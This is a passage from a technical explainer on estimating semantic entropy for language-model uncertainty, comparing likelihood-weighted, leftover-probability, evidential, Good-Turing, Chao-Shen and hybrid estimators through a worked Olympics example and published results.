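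The normalised value is no longer a probability. In the Olympics example, suppose that "St. Louis" takes four tokens and "It was St. Louis." takes seven, including the end token. The short string's probability of 0.20 becomes 0.67, and the long string's 0.12 becomes 0.74. The less probable string now has the larger weight, and these two weights alone add up to 1.41. Farquhar and colleagues say they rescale because cluster "probabilities" could otherwise exceed one. The rescaled shares add up to one, but they are still not probabilities of meanings, and the estimate no longer approaches the semantic entropy as the sample grows.

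Normalisation also makes the weights more alike. If one twenty-token answer is 100 times as probable as another, its normalised weight is only 1.26 times as large. Full-sentence answers of similar length therefore get nearly equal weights. If the estimator counts every draw, including repeats, the result is then close to the discrete estimate.

The next table shows the estimates for the ten Olympics answers. The length-normalised row assumes two tokens for each one-word answer and six for "The host was London." These counts again include the end token.

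| Estimator | Each distinct string once | Every draw |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 formula, average over clusters | 2.97 | 2.78 |
| Average over answers (LM-Polygraph "mean") | 2.16 | 1.68 |
| LM-Polygraph "direct" | 2.58 | 1.49 |
| 2024 rescaled sum | 1.06 | 0.67 |
| 2024 rescaled sum, length-normalised | 1.18 | 0.86 |

A paper that reports "semantic entropy" without detail could have used any of these, and a threshold tuned on one does not transfer to another.

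### Wrong probabilities

Even the correct formula gives wrong estimates if the recorded sequence probabilities are wrong. Ciosek and colleagues found such an error in the code that Farquhar and colleagues released. The code did not store the end token's probability, so the probabilities of the generated strings sometimes added up to more than one.

Without the end token, the product is the probability that an answer begins with the given words. Suppose a model answers "Chicago" with probability 0.05 and "Chicago, Illinois" with probability 0.04. The product recorded for "Chicago" is at least 0.09, because it includes the longer answer. If both strings appear in the sample, the sum for the cluster includes the 0.04 twice. The error is small when the model almost always stops after the given words, and larger for short answers that it often extends.

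Ciosek and colleagues fixed a second bug, in which an error by the entailment model could occasionally put two identical strings in different meaning clusters. They do not report how much either bug affected the published results.

Errors of this kind are not visible after rescaling, because the shares add up to one whether or not the probabilities were right. One check is to add up the probabilities of the distinct strings before rescaling. A total above one proves that some of them are wrong. Each string must be counted only once, because a total over all draws can exceed one even when the probabilities are correct, as the 1.03 in the Olympics example does.

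The probabilities must also come from the same distribution as the answers. Software often reports the model's original token probabilities even when the sampler used a different temperature or excluded unlikely tokens. Suppose a model's answer is one of two single words with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. At temperature 0.5, the sampler squares and rescales these to 0.94 and 0.06. Counting estimates the entropy of the sampler's distribution, which is 0.22. Whenever both words appear, weighting by the original probabilities gives 0.50, the entropy at temperature 1.

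A cut-off on unlikely tokens has a similar effect. If the sampler keeps 90% of the probability at each step, it raises the probability of every permitted token by a factor of 1/0.9. This multiplies the probability of a twenty-token string by 8.2 and that of a three-token string by 1.4. Because the factor depends on length, rescaling the cluster probabilities does not cancel it. Applying the same temperature and cut-off to the token probabilities before multiplying them fixes the problem, as does sampling without either. McCabe and colleagues sampled at temperature 1 with no cut-off, so their probabilities matched their sampler.

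Kuhn and colleagues state that the answers must come from p(s|x), but one of their two sampling methods was multinomial beam sampling. Beam methods keep several partial answers and favour the more probable ones, so the answers are not independent draws from the model's distribution.

### Weighted and counted estimates compared

Farquhar and colleagues made the first large comparison of the discrete and weighted versions in their *Nature* paper. They tested LLaMA 2 Chat, Falcon Instruct and Mistral Instruct models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on 400 questions from each of five datasets. The answers were single sentences averaging 96 characters. Averaged over the datasets, the discrete version performed "similarly" to the weighted one at detecting wrong answers.

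The models are now several generations old, and the experiment was not a clean test of what sequence probabilities can add. The weighted version used length normalisation, which gives sentence-length answers similar weights, and the released code had the end-token bug. The comparison also measured only error detection, not how close either estimate came to the true entropy. Ciosek and colleagues later tested the rescaled estimator with and without length normalisation. With five answers per question, the normalised version's AUROC was always within 0.012 of plain counting's.

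In an appendix, McCabe and colleagues computed each meaning's share of ten answers, once from counts and once from sequence probabilities, for five models and four datasets. They compared the two distributions by total variation distance, which is the amount of probability that must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. The average distance ranged from 0.001 for Gemma-3-12B on the HotpotQA dataset to 0.053 for Llama-3.1-8B on the biomedical dataset BioASQ. In the Olympics example, the distance between the counted and weighted shares is 0.14 if each string counts once.

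The average distance may understate how much the distributions differ on difficult questions. If all ten answers to a question have the same meaning, both methods give that meaning a share of one and the distance is zero, so easy questions lower the average. Length normalisation may also have reduced the distances. McCabe and colleagues do not state whether they used it, but distances this small suggest that they did. The raw probabilities of full sentences can easily differ by factors of 100 or more, which would often move the shares far from the counts.

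The weighted entropy estimate fell short of the reference value by about as much as the discrete one did at each sample size, and McCabe and colleagues found no clear advantage for it in detecting wrong answers. They conclude that current methods may underuse the information in the sequence probabilities.

They found one situation in which weighting helped. On 131 questions with several acceptable answers each, Gemma-3-12B produced three cases where 100 answers contained only two meanings, one extremely rare. In these cases, the rare meaning happened to appear among the first ten answers, and the reference entropy was below 0.05. One rare answer in ten makes the discrete estimate 0.33, whereas weighting gives the rare meaning a share close to its small probability.

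This is the reverse of the case in the last row of the earlier table. Reducing the weight of a rare meaning is right if it is the only rare meaning, but wrong if there are many others. Ten answers are rarely enough to tell which is true. Comparing the estimate with the reference value is not an impartial test either, because the reference value is also likelihood-weighted and shares some of the errors of a weighted estimate from ten answers.

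## Using the probability the sampled answers leave over

In the Olympics example, the probabilities of the distinct strings in the sample sum to 0.51. Rescaling discards the other 0.49, the leftover string probability, which is the chance that an eleventh answer would be a string that has not appeared yet.

The leftover probability is exact for a given sample, as long as the probabilities are correct and match the sampler. They don't match if the sampler applies the 90% cut-off described earlier but the leftover is computed from the original probabilities. In that case, up to 27% of the original probability of three-token answers belongs to strings the sampler can never produce.

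### New strings and new meanings

A new string can have the same meaning as one already sampled. If the eleventh answer were "The 1904 Games took place in St. Louis", its probability would be part of the 0.49, but it would add no new city to the list. The leftover probability is therefore the missing mass, which belongs to meanings outside the sample, plus the probability of new wordings for meanings already in it. In the example, the missing mass could be anything from 0 to 0.49.

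Sequence probabilities alone can't separate the two parts, but the counts provide some evidence. St. Louis came up in five of the ten samples, although its two sampled wordings have a combined probability of only 0.32. Unsampled wordings may account for the difference, but it could also be chance, since a meaning with probability 0.32 appears at least five times in ten draws about 19% of the time. Good-Turing estimation, covered in the next section, uses the counts to estimate the missing mass directly.

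### Limits on the entropy

One can work out how low the entropy could be without knowing how the leftover probability is divided. This is possible because a meaning's probability is at least the sum of the probabilities of its distinct sampled strings, a constraint that Ciosek and colleagues state and use to restrict a Bayesian posterior. The meaning's probability equals that sum only if the sample contains every wording the model could use for that meaning.

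Let q_i be the sum for meaning i, with q_1 the largest, and let r be the leftover. As before, φ(p) = −p log p. Entropy is concave, so its minimum over all the permitted distributions is at a corner, where a single meaning receives the whole of r. Because φ is concave too, adding r to a large probability raises the entropy less, or lowers it more, than adding r to a small one. The minimum therefore gives everything to the largest cluster:

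SE(x) ≥ φ(q_1 + r) + Σ φ(q_i), summed over the other observed clusters

In the Olympics example, St. Louis rises to 0.81 and the other cities stay at 0.11, 0.05, 0.02 and 0.01, which gives an entropy of 0.69 nats. Other ways of assigning the 0.49 give a higher entropy.

| Assignment of the leftover 0.49 | Entropy |
|---|---|
| All to St. Louis | 0.69 |
| All to one new city | 1.23 |
| As evenly as possible, with 5 possible meanings | 1.57 |
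| As evenly as possible, with 10 possible meanings | 2.11 |
| As evenly as possible, with 20 possible meanings | 2.57 |
| Evenly over 1,000 new cities | 4.62 |

The entropy has no upper limit unless something caps the number of possible meanings. Every tenfold increase in the number of new cities sharing the 0.49 adds 1.13 nats. With a cap, the highest entropy comes from using the leftover probability to raise the least probable meanings to a common level, as in the three middle rows.

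The minimum shows that one of the earlier estimates is wrong. Weighting every draw, including repeats, gave 0.67, which is impossible for this model. That method gave London a share of 0.107, but London's two sampled strings already have a combined probability of 0.11. Counting each distinct string once avoids this problem because it divides each meaning's summed probability by a total of at most one, so no meaning's share falls below its proven minimum.

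When all ten answers agree, the lower limit is zero, as are the discrete and likelihood-weighted estimates, but the upper limit depends on the leftover probability. Suppose the model has at most 20 possible meanings. If the leftover is 0.02, the entropy is at most 0.16. If it is 0.30, the entropy could be as high as 1.49. A small leftover can therefore confirm that an estimate of zero is nearly right, though a large one doesn't prove the estimate wrong. Ciosek and colleagues point out that even with a single answer, the entropy must be close to zero if that answer's probability is close to one.

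### Unobserved Probability

The simplest way to use the leftover is as an uncertainty score in its own right. Kunitomo-Jacquin, Marrese-Taylor and Fukuda (2025), in *On the Role of Unobserved Sequences on Sample-based Uncertainty Quantification for LLMs*, proposed this under the name Unobserved Probability:

UP(x) = 1 − Σ p(s|x), summed over the distinct sampled strings

The Olympics question scores 0.49. The method doesn't require grouping answers by meaning, and it doesn't estimate semantic entropy. Its inventors acknowledge that it ignores uncertainty among the sampled answers. If a model produces each of two contradictory strings with probability 0.5, and both appear in the sample, the score is zero while the semantic entropy is 0.69.

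The paper warns against leaving the end token out of an answer's probability, which causes the same double counting as with "Chicago" and "Chicago, Illinois". In its example, a model answers "vatican" with probability 0.48 and "vatican city" with probability 0.32, so the leftover is 0.20. Without the end token, "vatican" would count as 0.8, because that includes the 0.32 for "vatican city", and the leftover would be −0.12.

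Length normalisation causes a bigger problem. With the token counts assumed earlier, the normalised values of the seven Olympics strings add up to 2.71, so the "leftover" is −1.71. Each new string lowers the score further, which makes a varied sample look more certain than a repetitive one.

Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues tested both versions on 500 TriviaQA questions with the model Falcon-40B-Instruct. They used two prompts, one asking for the briefest possible answer and the other for a single complete sentence. The version with the end token and no normalisation was about as good at detecting wrong answers as predictive entropy, which averages the negative log-probabilities of the sampled strings and ignores meaning. It was nearly as good with one answer as with several, whereas both forms of semantic entropy need at least two. The normalised version without the end token did poorly,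 and its AUROC fell sharply with more sampled answers.

Three of the same researchers and a fourth ran a larger experiment with the end-token version of Unobserved Probability, reported in *Evidential Semantic Entropy for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (Kunitomo-Jacquin, Marrese-Taylor and colleagues, 2026). They drew five short answers per question from ten models on four datasets. The mean AUROC over the 40 model-dataset combinations was 0.756 for Unobserved Probability and 0.775 for likelihood-weighted semantic entropy. The two were almost level on the five base models, at 0.780 and 0.782, but Unobserved Probability scored lower on the five instruction-tuned models, at 0.731 against 0.767.

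### Evidential Semantic Entropy

The 2026 paper's main proposal is to combine the leftover probability with the probabilities of the observed meanings. It uses the theory of belief functions, also called evidence theory or Dempster-Shafer theory, which Arthur Dempster introduced and Glenn Shafer developed in a 1976 book.

Ordinary probability theory divides a total of one among individual outcomes. Belief functions can also assign part of the total, called mass, to a set of outcomes. Mass on a set means that the outcome is in the set, with no information about which member it is. The "belief" in an outcome is the mass assigned to it alone, and its "plausibility" adds the mass of every larger set that contains it. In the Olympics example, St. Louis has mass 0.32, and the 0.49 goes to the set of all possible meanings. The belief in St. Louis is therefore 0.32 and its plausibility is 0.81, which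 are the lowest and highest probabilities that the sampled strings allow.

Evidential Semantic Entropy turns these masses into one number in five steps:

1. Sample the answers and compute their sequence probabilities, with the end token and without length normalisation.
2. Group the answers by meaning, and also record when one meaning is a more specific version of another.
3. List the possible meanings as mutually exclusive outcomes, adding one outcome for "any other answer".
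4. Give each observed cluster the summed probability of its distinct strings, and give the leftover to the set of all outcomes.
5. Divide the mass of each set equally among its members, and compute the Shannon entropy of the result.

The equal division in step 5 produces what are known in the theory as pignistic probabilities, which are meant for placing bets. The Olympics example has six outcomes, the five cities and "any other answer", so each receives 0.49/6 = 0.082.

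| Outcome | Own mass | Share of leftover | Pignistic probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| St. Louis | 0.32 | 0.082 | 0.402 |
| London | 0.11 | 0.082 | 0.192 |
| Chicago | 0.05 | 0.082 | 0.132 |
| Paris | 0.02 | 0.082 | 0.102 |
| Athens | 0.01 | 0.082 | 0.092 |
| Any other answer | 0 | 0.082 | 0.082 |

The entropy is 1.61, compared with 1.06 after rescaling.

Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues illustrate the method with a question about whose coronation a William Walton march was written for. The sample contains "george vi" in two spellings, "queen elizabeth ii", "queen elizabeth" and "edward viii". "Queen elizabeth" is less specific than "queen elizabeth ii", so its mass goes to a set of two outcomes, Elizabeth II and any other Elizabeth. In one scenario, the strings have a total probability of 0.8. In the other, each string is half as probable and the total is 0.4. Rescaling gives 1.07 nats in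 both cases, while Evidential Semantic Entropy gives 1.27 and 1.52. (The paper computes entropies in bits; the values here are in nats.)

But the second scenario could also be less uncertain than the first. Its lowest possible entropy is 0.59, against 0.94 in the first, because its larger leftover could consist of other ways to say "George VI". A larger leftover widens the range of possible entropies in both directions. Evidential Semantic Entropy picks one point in that range by dividing the leftover equally.

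Equal division is hard to justify as a description of a language model. St. Louis gets no more of the leftover than Athens, although the model named it five times as often. Unseen meanings also get a smaller share when the sample is more varied, even though a varied sample is normally a reason to expect more of them. "Any other answer" receives half of the leftover if all the answers agree, but only an eleventh if ten answers have ten different meanings. Since all unseen meanings count as one outcome, the estimate for k observed meanings can't exceed log(k + 1) when none is a version of another.

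The next table shows the method's results on the four distributions used earlier for likelihood weighting. The values are exact averages over samples of ten answers, again assuming one wording per meaning.

| Distribution over meanings | True entropy | Counting | Weighted, each string once | Evidential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten, equally likely | 2.30 | 1.77 | 1.86 | 1.96 |
| Fifty, equally likely | 3.91 | 2.18 | 2.21 | 2.31 |
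| One at 0.9, one at 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.28 |
| One at 0.9, ten at 0.01 | 0.56 | 0.31 | 0.06 | 0.28 |

The evidential estimate is always closer to the truth on average than the weighted one, but it is still far too low when there are many meanings. These conditions are favourable, because with one wording per meaning all the leftover probability is missing mass. At the other extreme, suppose a model always states the same fact but has a hundred equally likely ways to word it. Ten answers then leave over at least 0.90 of the probability, and the evidential estimate is about 0.69, although the true entropy is zero.

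### Measured gains on short answers

The 40 combinations in the 2026 experiment covered Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral models with 7 to 40 billion parameters. The datasets were TriviaQA, SQuAD, Natural Questions (real Google searches) and SVAMP (arithmetic word problems), with 500 questions from each. The prompt asked for answers as brief as possible, and GPT-4o-mini judged a separate low-temperature answer to each question.

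Evidential Semantic Entropy had the highest mean AUROC among the entropy methods at 0.793, followed by Kernel Language Entropy at 0.781, likelihood-weighted semantic entropy at 0.775 and the discrete version at 0.768. Kernel Language Entropy, from Nikitin and colleagues, is based on degrees of similarity between answers. The other baselines were predictive entropy, Unobserved Probability, asking the model whether its answer is true, and a classifier trained on the model's internal representations.

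The gain over likelihood weighting is under two points but consistent, with the evidential score higher in 37 of the 40 combinations. Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues report that the win rates against all seven baselines are statistically significant. Their test counts each combination as a separate trial, which probably overstates the evidence because the combinations share datasets and closely related models. On instruction-tuned models alone, the advantage over Kernel Language Entropy was not significant.

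The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of the leftover probability, because the new method uses different sequence probabilities from standard semantic entropy and groups answers differently. The paper's ablation compares only ways of computing an entropy from the masses, and the pignistic version beat all four alternatives.

Two published examples show how the leftover probability changes the estimate when all the sampled answers have the same meaning. Asked who created the fictional Sergeant Cuff, Falcon-40B-Instruct answered Charles Dickens instead of Wilkie Collins. The leftover was 0.20, and the evidential estimate was 0.33 nats while the weighted estimate was zero. For a question the model correctly answered with "albedo", the leftover was 0.10, the evidential estimate was 0.20 nats and the weighted estimate was again zero. The evidential estimate is higher for the wrong answer,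 and a method based only on the observed meanings could not have produced that difference.

Another approach is to sample from the leftover probability to find which meanings it contains, instead of dividing it by rule. In *Don't Throw Away Your Beams*, Fadeeva, Goloburda and colleagues (2025) first use beam search to find a few highly probable strings and weight each by its own probability. They then draw the remaining answers at random, excluding those strings, and divide the leftover equally among them. If the first three strings in the Olympics example were the two for St. Louis and the one-word "London", their total weight would be 0.40, and seven further answers would get 0.086 each. Fadeeva and colleagues tested this method with scores based on similarity between answers, not with semantic entropy. It sometimes beat beam search alone, but not systematically, and the gains depended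 on how many strings came from each source.

### Long answers

Even when answers are short, the sampled ones often leave over a substantial probability. Fadeeva and colleagues used beam search to look for the ten most probable answers to each of 2,000 TriviaQA questions with the base version of Gemma 3 4B. The ten answers had a total probability above 0.84 for only 22.7% of the questions, and for 30–40% of those with answers of up to three tokens. Ten random draws usually cover less probability because many are repeats.

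The probability left over by the sampled answers approaches one as answers get longer. *LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) measures a model's branching factor, the effective number of choices it has for each token. The branching factor is the exponential of the entropy per token, so a model with branching factor B has effectively B^L different answers of L tokens. The paper reports values of about 1.2 at the start of answers from strongly aligned models, and up to 12 for the corresponding base models. If 1.2 held throughout, there would be about 6 effective answers of ten tokens, 38 of twenty and 9,100 of fifty. Ten equally likely answers out of 9,100 cover about 0.1% of the probability.

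Drawing more answers is not a practical remedy. *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?* (2020) found that 1,000 samples from machine translation models covered an average of 16.4% to 57.8% of the probability on text held out from the training data, depending on the language pair. On separate test sets, the average was 6.9% to 9.1% for English and German, and below 1% for pairs involving Nepali or Sinhala.

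With so much probability left over, the lower limit on entropy is almost uninformative. Suppose ten long answers have a total probability of 0.001, half of it on one meaning and the rest split evenly among four others. The lowest possible entropy is then about 0.005 nats. Unobserved Probability is close to one for every question, and the small differences between questions depend heavily on answer length. Evidential Semantic Entropy approaches log(k + 1), where k is the number of observed meanings, so it does little more than count them. This can happen even with brief answers. When Falcon-40B-Instruct was asked which mountain peak is farthest from the Earth's centre, the leftover probability was 0.998 and the evidential estimate was 1.79, the maximum for six outcomes.

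Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues accept that their method overestimates uncertainty for long answers and recommend it only for short ones. Length normalisation can't help, because the normalised values are not probabilities.

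## Correcting for meanings that were never sampled

The ten answers to the Olympics question name five cities, and the model may be able to name more. Sequence probabilities show only that the missing mass, the total probability of those other cities, is between 0 and 0.49, and a user with black-box access can't compute even that range. The counts also provide evidence, since an eleventh answer could easily add a new meaning if many of the sampled meanings appeared only once, while the sample has probably found nearly all of the meanings if each appeared several times.

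Ecologists face the same problem when a forest survey may have missed some species, and several of the methods below come from ecology. The methods first estimate the missing mass or the number of possible meanings, then use the result to raise the entropy estimate.

### The Good-Turing estimate

The statistician I. J. Good published the standard estimate of the missing mass in 1953. It grew out of wartime codebreaking with Alan Turing. If f₁ is the number of singletons among N answers, the estimate is

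missing mass ≈ f₁/N

Chicago, Paris and Athens are the three singletons in the Olympics sample, so the estimate is 0.3 and the estimated coverage is 0.7.

A leave-one-out argument shows why singletons matter. If one of the ten answers is set aside, its meaning is absent from the other nine exactly when that answer is a singleton. Repeating this for each answer gives ten trials of whether the next answer brings a new meaning, and in three of them it does. Because the answers are independent draws, each trial has the same chance of producing a new meaning, which is the expected missing mass after nine answers.

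The Good-Turing estimate is therefore exactly right on average for a sample one answer smaller than the one at hand. In symbols, a meaning with probability p is absent from N answers with probability (1 − p)^N, so

E[missing mass] = Σ p(1 − p)^N

E[f₁/N] = Σ p(1 − p)^(N−1)

Ben-Hamou, Boucheron and Ohannessian (2017), in *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts*, express the same relation in reverse, with the expected missing mass after N answers equal to the expected share of singletons among N + 1 answers. They describe f₁/N as a jackknife estimator because, like other jackknife estimators, it comes from leaving out one observation at a time.

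The difference between the two sums is Σ p²(1 − p)^(N−1), which is never negative, so the estimate is slightly too high on average. The bias is at most 1/N for any distribution. For ten answers, the largest possible bias is 0.039, which occurs when there are ten equally likely meanings.

Scatter is a much bigger problem. Suppose a model has two possible meanings with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. In 35% of samples of ten, the rarer meaning never appears, so the missing mass is 0.1, but the estimate is 0 because there are no singletons. In another 39%, the rarer meaning appears exactly once, so no mass is missing, but the estimate is 0.1. The average estimate, 0.039, is close to the average missing mass, 0.035, but the estimate is wrong by 0.1 in about three samples out of four.

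Rajaraman, Thangaraj and Suresh (2017) show in *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* that the worst-case mean squared error is between 0.608/N and 0.618/N when the number of answers, N, is large. With ten answers, this means a root mean squared error of about 0.25. In their most difficult example, the meanings are equally likely and slightly outnumber the answers. An exact calculation for ten answers and twelve such meanings gives a root mean squared error of 0.26.

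*Mean-Squared Accuracy of Good-Turing Estimator* (Skorski, 2021) proves that 0.608 is the correct constant and extends the result to a limited number of possible meanings. For ten answers and at most five possible meanings, the formula gives a worst-case error of about 0.20.

A better estimator could improve on this only to a limited extent. Rajaraman and colleagues prove that every estimator has a worst-case mean squared error of at least about 0.25/N, which for ten answers is a root mean squared error of about 0.16. An estimate of 0.3 from ten answers is therefore rough evidence that the missing mass is neither negligible nor most of the total.

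The same method works on strings, and we can check it with the Olympics example. Five of the seven distinct strings appeared once, so the Good-Turing estimate of the probability of a new string is 0.5. The exact value from the sequence probabilities is 0.49, though the close agreement is partly luck. If the estimate of 0.3 for new meanings were also right, the remaining 0.19 would be the probability of new wordings of the five cities already named.

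### From missing mass to entropy

When a sample misses some meanings, the discrete estimator gives the observed meanings too much total probability and leaves out the unobserved meanings' contribution to the entropy. The Chao-Shen estimator, which Anne Chao and Tsung-Jen Shen proposed in 2003, addresses these two errors in turn.

The first step multiplies each observed share by the estimated coverage:

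p̃_i = (1 − f₁/N) × n_i/N

The shrunken shares add up to 0.7 in the Olympics example, which leaves 0.3 for unseen cities.

The second step makes up for the entropy of unseen meanings without guessing what they are. It divides each observed meaning's contribution by the chance that a meaning with that probability appears in N answers:

Ĥ_CS = −Σ p̃_i log p̃_i / (1 − (1 − p̃_i)^N), summed over the k observed clusters

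This is the Horvitz-Thompson weighting mentioned earlier. A meaning with a 52% chance of appearing in a sample is missed 48% of the time, so counting it 1/0.52 ≈ 1.9 times when it does appear corrects for the absences on average. If the true probabilities replaced p̃_i, the average of the estimate over samples would equal the semantic entropy exactly.

| Meaning | Observed share | Shrunken share | Contribution | Chance of appearing | Corrected contribution |
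|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| St. Louis | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.367 | 0.987 | 0.372 |
| London | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.275 | 0.779 | 0.353 |
| Chicago | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.186 | 0.516 | 0.361 |
| Paris | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.186 | 0.516 | 0.361 |
| Athens | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.186 | 0.516 | 0.361 |
| Total | 1.00 | 0.70 | 1.20 | | 1.81 |

The Chao-Shen estimate is 1.81 nats, against 1.36 from counting. Nearly all of the increase comes from the second step, division. Dividing alone, with the original shares, would give 1.77, while shrinking the shares alone would lower the estimate to 1.20. The estimate depends little on the exact missing mass here. Changing the missing mass from 0.3 to 0.5 would raise the estimate only to 1.84, because smaller shares reduce both the contributions and the chances they are divided by. The missing mass matters much more when nearly every answer is a singleton.

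The next table compares counting with Chao-Shen on the four distributions used earlier. It shows averages over all samples of ten answers, with the root mean squared error in brackets.

| Distribution over meanings | True entropy | Counting | Chao-Shen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten, equally likely | 2.30 | 1.77 (0.56) | 2.39 (0.44) |
| Fifty, equally likely | 3.91 | 2.18 (1.73) | 4.02 (0.71) |
| One at 0.9, one at 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.27 (0.22) | 0.35 (0.26) |
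| One at 0.9, ten at 0.01 | 0.56 | 0.31 (0.38) | 0.48 (0.44) |

Chao-Shen is closer to the truth on average than counting in every row. With fifty equally likely meanings, it removes almost all of a very large bias and cuts the error by more than half. But when one meaning dominates, its error is larger than that of counting because it varies more from sample to sample. A single rare answer among ten raises the Chao-Shen estimate from 0 to 0.53, but the counting estimate only to 0.33. Whether the correction helps therefore depends on the question, and questions with one dominant answer are common.

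### Samples with all singletons or none

If all ten answers have different meanings, the estimated coverage is zero, and every term in the Chao-Shen formula becomes 0 × log 0 divided by 0, which is undefined. This can easily happen with open-ended questions. If fifty meanings are equally likely, ten answers will all differ in meaning 38% of the time.

Software needs a convention for this case. The Python library infomeasure, which McCabe and Huang used, reduces the number of singletons by one, so the estimated missing mass is 0.9 instead of 1. The estimate for ten different answers is then 4.82 nats, the entropy of about 124 equally likely meanings. The table above uses this convention, which accounts for much of the error in its second row. Another library could return an error or the discrete estimate of 2.30 nats, so published results for "Chao-Shen" may depend on an undocumented choice.

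With no singletons, the estimated coverage is one and the shares don't change. Dividing by each meaning's chance of appearing can still raise the estimate slightly. In a sample of ten answers, every observed meaning then has a share of at least 0.2, so its chance of appearing is at least 0.89 and its contribution rises by at most 12%. For counts of 8 and 2, the estimate rises from 0.50 to 0.54. If all ten answers have the same meaning, the estimate stays at zero, so Chao-Shen does not correct false zeros.

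### How many meanings are possible?

The number of possible meanings, K, would be useful for several of the corrections discussed earlier, and coverage leads directly to an estimate of it. If all meanings are equally likely, k observed meanings out of K have a total probability of k/K. Setting k/K equal to the Good-Turing coverage gives

K ≈ kN/(N − f₁)

For the Olympics question this is 5 × 10/7 = 7.1, which suggests about two cities beyond the five in the sample.

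The relation between coverage and K is exact only for equally likely meanings. Coverage is the total probability of the sampled meanings, not the share of possible meanings that were sampled. The two differ because common meanings tend to appear first. For the model with one meaning at 0.9 and ten at 0.01 each, a sample with nine common answers and one rare one covers 0.91 of the probability but only two of the eleven meanings. The formula gives 2.2 possible meanings, whether it uses the estimated coverage or the exact value.

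Other formulas give different estimates from the same counts. Chao's older estimator, Chao1, also uses f₂, the number of meanings that appear exactly twice. It estimates K as k + f₁²/(2f₂), which is 9.5 in the example, where only London appeared twice. This formula is undefined if f₂ is zero. A bias-corrected version, k + f₁(f₁ − 1)/(2(f₂ + 1)), avoids that problem and gives 6.5.

More elaborate methods cannot make up for having too few samples. McCabe and Huang cite a theorem that estimating K reliably requires at least about K/log K draws, and on that basis they call estimating K from ten draws "risky" once K exceeds 35. An entropy estimate can still be much better than the estimate of K it uses, because a very rare meaning adds as much to K as a common one but less to the entropy.

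### The hybrid estimator

At ICLR 2026, McCabe and colleagues presented a version of Chao-Shen for language models. It combines the Good-Turing count of possible meanings with a second count that uses the text of the answers.

Lin and colleagues proposed this graph-based count in 2024. Each answer is a point in a network, and the strength of the link between two answers is the average of their entailment probabilities in the two directions. The count is the sum of max(0, 1 − λ) over the eigenvalues λ of the network's normalised Laplacian, a matrix that describes the links. It equals the number of groups when answers are fully linked within groups and unlinked between them.

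If U is the graph-based count, the hybrid estimate of the number of possible meanings is

Ŝ = max(kN/(N − f₁), U), or simply U if all N answers differ in meaning

The hybrid entropy estimator uses k/Ŝ as the coverage in the Chao-Shen formula. For the Olympics question it gives 1.81, the same as before, unless the graph-based count exceeds 7.1. A count of 10 would raise it only to 1.84.

The two estimators differ more when the answers are unanimous. Suppose the answers are ten different strings with the same meaning, and the entailment model gives each pair a probability of 0.9 and each string a probability of 1 of entailing itself. The graph-based count is then 1.10 and the entropy estimate is 0.09 instead of zero. With pairwise probabilities of 0.7, the estimate is 0.23, while for ten identical strings it is still zero. The hybrid estimator can therefore distinguish between questions that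 all the count-based methods score as zero. But the difference comes from the entailment probabilities between wordings, which are at best indirect evidence of meanings outside the sample.

The other special case is a sample in which all ten answers differ in meaning. The formula has a value here, but an odd one. The graph-based count cannot exceed the number of answers, so Ŝ is at most ten and the "coverage" k/Ŝ is at least one, which implies that no meanings are missing. The division step still raises the estimate well above the counting estimate, to between 3.5 and 3.7 nats for any graph-based count from 2 to 10.

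| Counts in a sample of ten | Counting | Chao-Shen | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 or slightly more |
| 9, 1 | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 5, 2, 1, 1, 1 | 1.36 | 1.81 | 1.81 |
| 2 and eight singletons | 2.16 | 3.81 | 3.81 |
| Ten singletons | 2.30 | Undefined (4.82 by convention) | 3.5 to 3.7 |

(The second and third hybrid values assume that the graph-based count is no larger than the Good-Turing count.) In the last two rows, replacing the only repeat with a new meaning makes the sample more varied, but the hybrid entropy estimate falls, and the estimated number of possible meanings falls from 45 to at most 10.

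### Errors on real model answers

McCabe and colleagues tested the estimators on five instruction-tuned models with 3.8 to 12 billion parameters: Gemma-2, Gemma-3, Llama-3.1, Mistral and Phi-3.5. The questions came from HotpotQA, SQuAD 2.0, BioASQ and POTATO, the set of 131 many-answer questions (for example, "Name a piece of classical music composed by Ludwig van Beethoven"). The models answered in single sentences. For each question, the researchers compared estimates from ten answers with the 100-answer reference value.

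The table gives the range of mean squared errors across the five models.

| Dataset | Counting | Chao-Shen | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0.09–0.68 | 0.08–0.56 | 0.06–0.45 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 0.18–1.43 | 0.15–0.91 | 0.12–0.75 |
| POTATO | 0.35–1.91 | 0.29–1.58 | 0.24–0.73 |
| BioASQ | 1.64–2.04 | 0.96–1.31 | 0.69–0.83 |

The hybrid estimator had the lowest error in all 20 combinations of model and dataset. Compared with counting, it reduced error by about a third on HotpotQA and by more than half on BioASQ, where counting was least accurate.

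The remaining errors are large. A mean squared error of 0.69 to 0.83 corresponds to a typical error of 0.83 to 0.91 nats, which makes the estimated effective number of meanings too high or too low by a factor of about 2.4. The hybrid estimate could therefore be the same for two questions, one with the equivalent of ten equally likely meanings and one with 24.

The gap between Chao-Shen and the hybrid is harder to interpret. Their formulas agree on most samples with several singletons, so most of the difference must come from samples with few singletons or with only singletons. When there are only singletons, the Chao-Shen estimate is undefined and its value has to be set by convention, but the paper does not state which convention it used. The hybrid's advantage over Chao-Shen may therefore come partly from a poor choice of convention.

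The reference value is also a weakness because it is itself an estimate, and probably a little too low. This makes counting look better than it is, but it can make a corrected estimator look worse, because an estimate equal to the true entropy would appear too high. The ten answers also appear to be the first ten of the same hundred. If so, the estimate and the reference share some of their sampling error and look closer than they would if the two samples were independent.

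None of this is likely to reverse the comparison with counting on BioASQ, because raising the reference values towards the truth would mostly add to the error of an estimator whose estimates are already too low.

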